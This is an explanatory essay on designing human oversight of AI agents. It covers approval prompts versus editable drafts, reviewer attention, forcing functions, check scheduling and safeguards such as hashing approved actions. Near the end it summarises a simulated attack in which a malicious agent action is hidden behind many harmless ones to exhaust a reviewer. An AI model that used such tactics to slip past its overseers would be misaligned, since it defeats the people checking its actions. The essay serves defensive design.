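None of these experiments changed only whether the reviewer could edit. The plan-editing experiment let people make changes at two stages, and the pilots' designs differed in who made the first proposal. The experiment by Beck and colleagues in the second section came closer, but half of the workers had to type a correction whenever they rejected a figure, whereas an editable suggestion lets people choose whether to change it.

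To isolate the effect of editing, a trial would have to show both groups the same proposals in the same layout. Both would see the full email with all three addresses, but only the editing group could change its fields. If one group saw only a short description, the results would partly reflect the missing information, which made a large difference in the experiment with four approval screens.

Researchers would also have to decide what happens after a refusal. If the task ended there, the approve-or-deny group would complete less work, making editing look better than it is. An agent that always returned a perfect second draft would bias the comparison toward approval instead. A fair compromise would be to prepare the second proposals in advance, with only some of the errors corrected, and show the same ones to anyone in either group who refuses.

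The errors should include some that are visible, such as a wrong address, and some that take a further step to find, such as an attachment that must be opened to see that it is last year's report. Editing probably helps more with the visible errors, so a trial that used only misspelled names would make editing look better than one that used only outdated attachments.

Errors should also be rare, as they are with a good agent, and this makes the trial expensive. Suppose each person sees one planted error, and the two designs have catch rates c₁ and c₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

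n = 7.85 × [c₁(1 − c₁) + c₂(1 − c₂)] / (c₁ − c₂)²

people. If the approve-or-deny group catches 15% of the errors and the editing group catches 25%, n is about 250. If Anthropic had divided its 1,053 testers between the two designs, it could have reliably detected an increase from 13.6% to about 20%. A trial with ten people per group, like the one with the pilots, can detect only enormous differences.

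The catch rate alone could still be misleading, because when errors are rare, the errors that editors introduce can outweigh the extra ones they catch, as in the error model in the second section. Researchers would therefore have to check every email sent, including those that were correct to begin with, and record how serious each remaining error was. Planting an error in every second email would make the trial much cheaper, but the reviewers would soon learn to expect errors, and there would be few correct emails for them to introduce errors into.

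## Does editing leave people with a better understanding?

A trial that counts misaddressed emails can show which design stops more errors, but not whether the consultant knows afterwards what she sent. Asking people whether they felt in control, or recording how much they clicked and typed, is easier than testing what they know, but neither is a reliable substitute.

### Why checking often misses the defect

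*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compares how well programmers thought they had checked an agent's work ("perceived oversight"), what they did to check it ("behavioural oversight"), and whether they fixed its errors ("effective oversight").

Each of the 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with an agent that wrote code directly into a file. This was a form of editable suggestion, since they could edit the file, run it on their own inputs and question the agent before handing in the work. The code also had to pass automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the checks, with a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the checks didn't detect.

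The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The catch rate varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task, but average confidence only varied from 3.8 to 4.5.

They rarely failed because they did nothing. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Number of silent-defect tasks |
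|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. More than half of the failures (23 of 43) came from generic checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for.

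One task shows why such checks fail. The agent had to total each member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this, even though cancellations were part of the task. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should have been zero. To think of that test, a programmer had to consider what a refund should do. In five cases, programmers produced output that revealed a defect but didn't realise what it meant.

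Programmers who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. Some of the extra time went to the repair itself, but they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed and the amount of cursor movement made no difference. Software that treats clicks and keystrokes as evidence of careful review could therefore give the highest ratings to people who reviewed less carefully.

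After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had worked. The catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%, although people were no more likely to make extra checks. They recognised more of the defects, but their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Visible failures seemed to help only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

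In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The study had no group that could only approve or deny, so it doesn't show whether being able to edit helped. But participants could change every line, and most still didn't work out what could be wrong with the code.

### What people learn by doing the work themselves

The best argument that editing improves understanding comes from research on memory. In 1978, the psychologists Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf showed that people remember words better if they produce them than if they only read them, which psychologists call the generation effect. Some of their volunteers read the pair "rapid – fast", while others saw "rapid – f" and had to supply a word with the same meaning. In 2007, Sharon Bertsch and colleagues combined 86 studies of the effect and found a moderate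 average advantage of 0.4 standard deviations.

The generation effect applies to what a person produces, and people who edit a draft usually produce little of it. If the consultant writes the email herself, she comes up with every address and chooses the attachment. If she instead deletes one address from a draft, she will probably remember that address, but the effect gives no reason to expect her to remember the attachment. Remembering a word also requires much less than understanding what an action will do.

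*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested understanding more directly. It gave 52 software developers two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors. The group with AI scored 17% lower. Anthropic, which ran the trial, compares this difference to nearly two letter grades. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

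The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had AI into six patterns of use.

| How people used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Left the coding to it | 19.5 min | 39% |
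| Relied on it more and more as they went on | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 31 min | 24% |

The lowest scorers took the longest and went back and forth with the assistant repeatedly, so being active was not enough. The highest scorers let the AI write the code and then made sure they understood it. Only 26 people were spread over six patterns, so each score depends on a handful of developers, and those who asked good questions may have been better learners to begin with. Still, the table suggests that asking why the code works matters more than who writes it.

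*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles. In the experiment, people worked alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. Those who had requested help did worse in the final phase. People who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would explain some of the difference.

### Do people who override an agent understand more?

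In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied how well people understand their own programs, which can differ from how well they learn a library. They had 54 computer science students build a browser game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some worked with an agent that proposed changes to their files, which they could accept, reject or overwrite. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the code or adapt the examples themselves.

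Students with the agent finished the game faster and met more of the requirements. Both groups then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. The agent group did much worse than the chatbot group, scoring more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. When both groups had to add features with only the chatbot's help, they did about equally well. The agent users started from better code but understood it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

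The study also compared agent users by how they reviewed the proposed changes.

| Way of reviewing | People | Average comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the next request, which accepted the changes automatically | 6 | 62% |
| Overwrote changes by hand or rejected them | 15 | 66% |
| Accepted all changes at once | 20 | 66% |
| Accepted changes one file at a time | 7 | 78% |

Students who overrode the agent understood their code no better than those who clicked "Accept All". The highest scores came from students who accepted changes file by file, which is a series of yes-or-no decisions. These students also scored highest on a test of background knowledge, though the pattern remained when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory. Many students appear in more than one row, and the study put rejecting a change and rewriting it in one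 category. Still, there is no sign in the figures that editing leads to more understanding than careful approval. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the average of students who had written their own code.

People can also understand more without editing anything, as they did when yes-or-no approval screens gave them better information.

What people edit may affect what they learn. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave eight developers a diagram of their project's main functions, which they could edit to direct a coding agent, and gave another eight only a chat window. Both groups passed all the tests for their three tasks, and their typical comprehension scores were similar (6.0 and 5.5 out of 16). Each group earned 44 points in total, but 37 of the diagram group's points came from explaining how parts of the project were connected, compared with 27 of the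 chat group's. The chat group was better at saying where a piece of code was.

The developers looked at the diagram but rarely edited it. Only 4 of their 47 requests to the agent were diagram edits, all by one person, so any benefit probably came from seeing the structure. All eight diagram users also admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

### The comfort of being able to change something

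People like having the option to edit even when it lets them change very little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), where they asked people to forecast students' scores on a standardised test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and the researchers told them the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

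When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, but about three quarters chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. In a second experiment, about 70% chose the model whether they could adjust its forecasts by 10 points or only 2, compared with 47% of those who could not adjust them. The forecasts were typically wrong by 17.5 points, so a 2-point adjustment could barely improve them, and greater accuracy can't explain why people valued it. In a third experiment, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

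This was useful in those experiments because the model forecast better than the participants, and the option to adjust it persuaded more of them to use it. With an agent's proposal, the same reassurance could make someone more willing to accept a draft she should reject. The consultant might shorten the greeting, feel that the email is now hers, and send it to the competitor. In the experiment with everyday tasks, however, people who edited plans became less confident in them.

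A better display can also make reviewers more confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* first tested an agent that already let people edit its plan, take over its web browser and approve important actions. Twelve employees of a technology company tried it on tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at that task gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

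In the next study, people judged an agent's finished answers using different summaries. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's steps looked reasonable. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the two displays.

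The researchers then built an interface around that list and tested it on 12 new people. Accuracy was 77% with it and 73% with the ordinary record of the agent's actions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. It rose most when people accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8. The interface put green check marks beside requirements the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong. The researchers suspect these marks contributed to the false confidence.

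People may misjudge their own effort too. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 students read Java code with and without an AI assistant. A small motor on the body buzzed every few seconds, and the students had to press a button in response. They responded 11% more slowly when they had the assistant, a sign of greater mental load, but they did not rate the work as any harder. Their comprehension was no better with the assistant, although most scores were already close to the maximum.

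The students in the browser game experiment rated fairly accurately how well they understood their code. They were judging their own knowledge, whereas the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were judging whether the code was right, which they could not know without finding the defect. Asking people whether they could explain the code may therefore be more useful than asking whether they are confident it is correct.

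### How attention fades while the agent works

An edit before the agent starts doesn't guarantee that the person will follow what happens next. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent to find and copy data in Excel files. During planning, all four studied the request, and most read the agent's plan closely. But while the agent wrote and ran the code, two looked around the room. At the end they mainly checked whether the Excel file looked right.

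Afterwards, none of the four people could say how many functions the program contained, and only two could explain what the first one did. Four people are too few for a general conclusion, and a competent reviewer might reasonably ignore the number of functions. Not knowing what the first function does is more serious, because the reviewer then can't judge how it would handle an unusual file.

More experienced users described the same habits in interviews. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it while it ran, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

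Much of the developers' effort went into planning. One developer described writing the central piece of code when an agent kept missing the point, then leaving the rest to the agent. Such a substantial edit requires the developer to understand the hardest part of the problem. But several developers then treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, although an agent's later steps often differ from its early task list.

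Many also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although code with silent defects can pass its tests. Others skimmed the code for anything odd. When they worked with an unfamiliar library or language, they tended to trust the agent and check its work less carefully.

One developer described their understanding of agent-written code as "very surface level". When they wanted to make a very small change, such as a different font size, they first spent quite a while working out the code. Changing an agent's work later can therefore force people to learn what they skipped when they accepted it, but only if they make the change themselves.

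### Which edits need understanding?

Some edits require only that people know what they want. The consultant can delete the competitor's address directly in the edit field because she knows her client, even if she has no idea how the email tool works. She can correct a wrong date or enter the agreed price in the same way.

Changes of taste require even less, since she can rewrite the greeting or shorten the message without knowing whether anything in it is true. Such changes can improve the email and may make it feel more like her own work, but they are not evidence of oversight. She can also adjust a number slightly without knowing whether it is correct.

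Other edits are safe only if the person knows how the parts of an action depend on one another, even if the edit is small. In one task in *Looks Fine to Me*, the agent's code merged overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes because it used "<=" (less than or equal to) where it needed "<" (less than). Fixing this required deleting only one character, but only 1 of 12 programmers managed it. The parts of shell commands and plans can also depend on one another, which may be why editing the alarm plan led to worse results.

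Asking the agent to make the change lets a person skip some of this understanding, because she only has to notice a symptom, such as a failed test, and write "fix this". Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that an agent could change other parts of the code in response, so they had to review everything again after each correction. If they reviewed only the line they had complained about, they could understand the final version less well than the first.

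How much understanding a person needs depends on what they have to do afterwards. In the browser game experiment, students with the agent did about as well as the others on questions about what would happen to the website if a piece of code changed, but worse on questions about what their code contained and what it was for. The consultant mainly needs the first kind of knowledge, which for her email means knowing who will receive what if she presses Send. A developer who maintains a program needs both kinds. One of the developers in the interviews reads and approves every line of agent-written code, because colleagues make decisions in meetings that depend on this developer knowing exactly how the code works.

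## How can editing and approval be combined?

A single task can use both designs. The consultant could edit the agent's plan, correct the draft email, and then approve or deny sending it. But each review takes time and attention, so designers have to choose which ones to keep.

### What should people be able to edit?

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, combines an editable plan with yes-or-no prompts (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The user types a request, and a lead agent writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language. Each step names the specialised agent that will carry it out, such as one that operates a web browser. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message. The lead agent then updates the plan, and nothing runs until the user accepts it.

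While the plan runs, a filter decides which actions need the user's separate approval. The developer sorts every type of action in advance. Actions that are never irreversible, such as scrolling, run without a prompt, while actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, need approval. Clicking a button is only sometimes irreversible, so a language model judges each click.

Twelve people tried the system for an hour, running three tasks at once. One task was to order a pizza, and another was the question about aquarium passes that most people got wrong in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Seven participants edited plans, usually to add their preferences, and three were disappointed that the agent didn't follow their changes. Six thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted an option besides yes and no.

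The study had no comparison group and didn't measure how many errors people caught. One participant noticed that the agent was looking up ticket prices on an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." This person could have interrupted the agent or taken over the browser, so being able to correct an error didn't ensure that they would try.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) puts a similar plan inside a document editor for scientists. A researcher can rewrite, add or delete steps, or take over any step herself. She can also edit what a step produces, for instance by removing irrelevant papers from search results before the agent summarises them. The agent can pause after each step or run through the whole plan.

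Sixteen researchers used both Cocoa and a chat window connected to the same agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer (median 4 out of 5, compared with 3) and about as easy to use, but didn't rate its results as more useful. With Cocoa, they spent 15% of the session correcting results or doing steps themselves. With the chat window, they spent 3% asking the agent to revise its output, which was the closest equivalent. They edited 28 of the 86 steps and removed about two of every 13 items the agent returned.

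People evidently edit when the software makes it easy. But the study didn't test whether their edits made the results more accurate, and it involved a chat window rather than an approve-or-deny prompt.

Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa in their own projects for a week. They kept more steps for themselves than they had in the laboratory, especially steps that required judgement, such as developing an argument. One often kept the last step because it contained the project's main new idea and they didn't trust the agent with it.

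A plan is a good place to change the approach or add a preference, such as an airline to avoid. People still need to check individual values such as names, amounts and dates, because the agent may fill them in wrongly even after the plan is edited, as in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment. They can check these better in the action's parameters just before it runs, because the agent may not have chosen them earlier. Text is easier to review as a finished draft, since people need to see all of it to judge its tone and completeness.

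### When should the software ask?

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied when interrupting a long task saves time. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. When the final result was wrong, participants usually went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

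The researchers built a model that adds up the expected time for all of this. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, the chance that its first mistake comes m steps after the last check is

pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p)

If the agent makes a mistake at step m and the next check comes after j steps, the person has to inspect m steps to find it, and the agent has to redo j − m + 1 steps. The software compares possible schedules of checks and picks the one with the shortest expected total time. The probability of a mistake and the time needed can differ from step to step.

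For example, one of the test tasks was to fill a shopping cart in eight steps of 20 seconds each. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the person checks only at the end, the agent must redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the person also checks after step 4, the agent redoes only three steps, which takes 60 seconds. The extra check saves time as long as it takes less than 80 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 7, the agent must redo two steps either way, and the earlier check only shortens the search for the mistake from seven steps to three.

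Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, using simulated agents that made mistakes at fixed points. Each person did similar tasks with the model's checks and with a single check at the end. The model's checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 81% of participants preferred them. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

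The experiment measured time but not how many errors went undetected. The model assumes that a person who confirms a step has noticed any mistake up to that point. But in the initial study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials.

The model also assumed that agents got 87.5% to 93% of steps right, so they would finish only about a third of tasks without an error. It would schedule fewer checks for a more accurate agent.

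The model counts only time, so it would treat sending a report to a competitor as no worse than any other mistake that takes as long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### Can more checks make a system less safe?

If reviewers get tired, each unnecessary prompt makes them a little less likely to stop the next dangerous action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) studied this effect in a simulation. Simple rules and a language model gave risk scores to 125 possible agent actions. Actions that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

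The reviewer catches every dangerous action until she has done C reviews. After that, her chance of catching one falls by two percentage points per review, until it reaches 20%. At her nth review, it is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer catches 100% up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the threshold to find what share of actions the system should send her.

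| Reviews before she tires (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulated system was safest when it let the actions that looked least risky run without review. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence about how quickly real people tire. The best share of actions to review also depends on the set of actions, and two thirds of those in the simulation needed approval or blocking. Most of a useful agent's actions are harmless, so the best share for it would probably be much lower.

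The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes at first, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue could explain the misses. A developer with reviewers like these testers would gain more from a better screen or an automatic check, such as Claude Code's classifier, than from fewer prompts.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, a malicious action that followed 50 harmless ones got through 40% of the time. When the system sent only 26%, the reviewer caught every attack until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. Limiting an agent's hourly requests would also make this attack harder.

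### Making people think before they answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people stop and think before deciding. The idea comes partly from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic pauses serve this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system suggested answers and was wrong a quarter of the time.

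Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI named the wrong ingredient to remove, the first group followed its suggestion 64% of the time. The other groups' requirements, called forcing functions, reduced this to 48% and raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27%. People who worked without AI still did better, getting 49% of the same questions right.

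Across all questions, people identified the right ingredient about equally often with forcing functions (57%) and without them (56%). When the AI was right, they must therefore have done slightly worse with forcing functions. A rough estimate from the averages is 67% with them and 72% without. This makes forcing functions most useful where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

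Participants rated the systems with forcing functions as more complex. On average, they trusted these systems and wanted to use them only slightly less, and those differences could have been due to chance. People who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The benefits also seemed larger for people who enjoy mental effort, so forcing functions may be less useful for the reviewers who most need them.

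The experiment found no significant difference between the three forcing functions. For someone reviewing an agent's actions, the wait would take the most time, because 30 seconds on each of 100 prompts adds up to 50 minutes. Answering first is useful only if the reviewer already knows something the software can compare with the proposal, such as the client's name or the amount on an invoice.

Newer tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI system's plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to say what a step in the plan assumed, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, and a third did both. The control group just clicked "Proceed".

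Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions worked best. People who answered it accepted faulty plans less often than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question. These results are weak support for adding such questions to an agent's plans. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful, so their opinions are a poor guide to which question works.

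The benefit may also disappear in difficult professional work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forcing functions did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on those judgments.

Requiring reviewers to fill in a field can also slow them down, but they can enter stock phrases, as hospital staff did when overriding alerts. A field works better if the answer depends on the case. For the consultant's email, "Why are you sending this?" would get "client report" every month, whereas "Which company should receive this?" gives the software an answer to compare with the addresses.

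Planted errors can show whether a reviewer is still paying attention, which none of these features does. Airport baggage scanners insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then show the screener that they were fake. An agent's approval screen could similarly display a wrong address occasionally. As in Anthropic's experiment, the software should change only the displayed text, so that the planted version can never run. If the draft is editable, the software also has to restore the real address before sending and keep the person's other changes.

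Measuring how often one reviewer catches planted errors takes many tests. If she catches 10 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Even this rough estimate would take 1,000 prompts if one in every 50 contained a planted error. A company can combine many employees' results to compare two versions of a screen. It should also vary the errors, so that reviewers don't learn to look for only one kind.

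### What the software has to guarantee

The system has to run exactly the action the person reviewed. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can act on out-of-date information because windows and web pages change while it works. Even a short delay between checking the screen and clicking can make the click land in the wrong place. Human approval makes the delay much longer, since the person may take hours to answer.

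For actions such as emails and payments, the software can store the complete action and run that stored copy, because if the agent writes the message again after approval, the new version may differ from the one on the screen. The software can also compute a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character, and compare it again just before running the action. The hash has to cover the contents of attached files, because a colleague could replace "report.pdf" with another version under the same name. It also has to cover any script that a command runs, because the script can change while the command stays the same.

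Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud servers, already works much like this. It can save a plan of its proposed changes to a file, which a person can read before applying it. If the servers' recorded state has changed in the meantime, Terraform will not apply the saved plan. An agent could similarly record any facts the approval depended on, such as an account balance, and ask for approval again if they change.

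Editing an action creates a new action, so the software should check the format, permissions and safety rules again after every edit. Suppose the consultant replaces the competitor's address with a client's private email account, and her company forbids sending reports to private accounts. If the software checked only the agent's draft, it would miss the violation.

However, these checks don't have to prompt the user again. Three Magentic-UI users found it excessive to approve a new plan when they had just requested the change themselves. The software could check the edited version and interrupt the user only if it finds a problem.

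Later steps also have to take the edit into account. If the consultant removes the third address but the agent continues with its old plan, it may invite the competitor to a meeting about the report or record that all three people received the report. Agents therefore need to receive the version that ran, not just a message that the user approved something.

When someone edits a step in Cocoa, the software checks whether the rest of the plan still makes sense and, if not, replaces the later steps. This happened 14 times in the laboratory study. Some participants wanted to keep the old steps because those steps' results could still be useful. The replacement steps also need review, since the person has approved only the earlier ones. Three Magentic-UI users asked that changes to the plan be easier to see.

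### Undo and dry runs

Software can let an agent act without asking first and make the action easy to reverse. Suppose an agent moves 1,000 files and puts ten in the wrong place, and each misplaced file that nobody notices leads to an hour of searching later. If the agent asks before every move and each answer takes ten seconds, the reviewer spends 2.8 hours answering. If the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, the other five lead to five hours of searching, for a total of 7.8 hours.

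If the agent doesn't ask but people notice half of the mistakes afterwards and need a minute to undo each one, the total is about 5.1 hours. If they can't undo anything, they lose an hour to each of the ten mistakes, and asking first is better. Undo is therefore especially useful for frequent actions that are quick to reverse and whose results people soon see. It also helps people who realise their mistake just after pressing a key, like those in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment.

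Some actions look reversible but aren't. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back a report that a competitor has already read. A mail program's "undo send" usually works by holding the message for a few seconds, so it is a short form of staging and can't recall a message after it has left.

A dry run works out what an action would do without doing it. For a command that deletes files, it could list the files, which are easier to judge than the command itself. A dry run can't show every consequence, though. Deleting a customer's record might trigger another program to cancel an order, and files created after the dry run might match the command and be deleted too. People can also approve a long list without reading it and miss an error.

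### Four actions

For the consultant's email, an editable draft is the best starting point because she knows her client and can quickly spot and delete a wrong address. The recipients should appear in full above the message, with their companies, and the attachment should open in a preview so she can see which quarter it covers. If a recipient works for a company she has never written to, the software can prompt her separately about that address. It should do so only in that case, because if it prompted her about every email, she would soon answer out of habit. A ten-second delay after she presses Send gives her a last chance to stop the message.

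A database deletion calls for a different combination. Suppose an agent wants to remove old test accounts from a company's customer database. Even if the command is one line long, changing a single condition could make it delete 12,000 accounts instead of 40, so editing it is dangerous for anyone who can't predict the effect. The reviewer should first estimate how many accounts the command will match. A dry run should then show her the actual number and some of the matching accounts, and she approves or refuses the deletion. If she refuses, she can explain which accounts to keep, and the new command needs a new dry run.

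The database can mark the accounts as deleted for 30 days before erasing them. During that time, the company can undo the mistake unless another program has already acted on it. If the law requires immediate erasure, the company loses this protection, and a second reviewer becomes more worthwhile.

The main danger of letting a reviewer edit a payment amount is anchoring, since she may correct a wrong figure only partway. It is safer to have her enter the amount from the invoice before she sees the agent's figure. The software then compares the two and stops the payment if they differ. It should also check the account number against one the company has already verified, because a fraudulent invoice can have a plausible amount and a false account.

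Once the details match, a yes-or-no prompt suits the last step. It should show the payee, amount and account as fixed text, so nobody can change them accidentally. This procedure would be too slow for hundreds of small payments to regular suppliers. A company could let those go through without approval, up to a daily limit, and save the reviewer's attention for new payees and large amounts.

A 40-file code change is too large to approve or deny in one decision, and few developers would edit all of it by hand. They can edit the agent's plan first, for example to exclude a part of the program that another team maintains. If the agent has to make the same kind of change in every file, it should stop after the first three so that a developer can correct any misunderstanding before the agent repeats it in the other 37. Zhou's results suggest that early checks save the most time.

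The agent can work on a separate copy of the code, called a branch, so that mistakes don't affect customers and the team can discard them. Tests act as a partial dry run. Reviewers should start with the files that handle money, passwords or stored data, and add at least one test for a risk specific to the task. They can correct small faults themselves and ask the agent to fix larger ones, but either change requires running the tests again.

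The last step is a yes-or-no decision on merging one exact version of the branch into the main program. The approval should lapse if the agent adds anything afterward. The team can usually reverse a merge, but not always its effects. If the new code changes the format of a live database, that change needs its own dry run and approval.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include many systems that companies use to screen job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act has no separate legal category for agents. How it treats an agent depends on the kind of work the agent does and whom it affects. An agent that ranks job candidates is high-risk, but the consultant's email assistant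 probably isn't.

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and decide not to use it. They must also be able to override or reverse its output and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as faces, two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

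These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

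Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, especially when it gives them information or recommendations for a decision. But awareness alone may not help much, since reminders to verify did not reliably reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator. A provider who only adds a warning might therefore address the requirement's wording without making oversight much more effective.

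The Act calls for "appropriate human-machine interface tools" but doesn't mention approval prompts or editable drafts, and it doesn't require a person to approve every action. As of April 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, a technical standard on human oversight was still a draft and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents. For now, providers have to work out for themselves which designs let people oversee an agent effectively.
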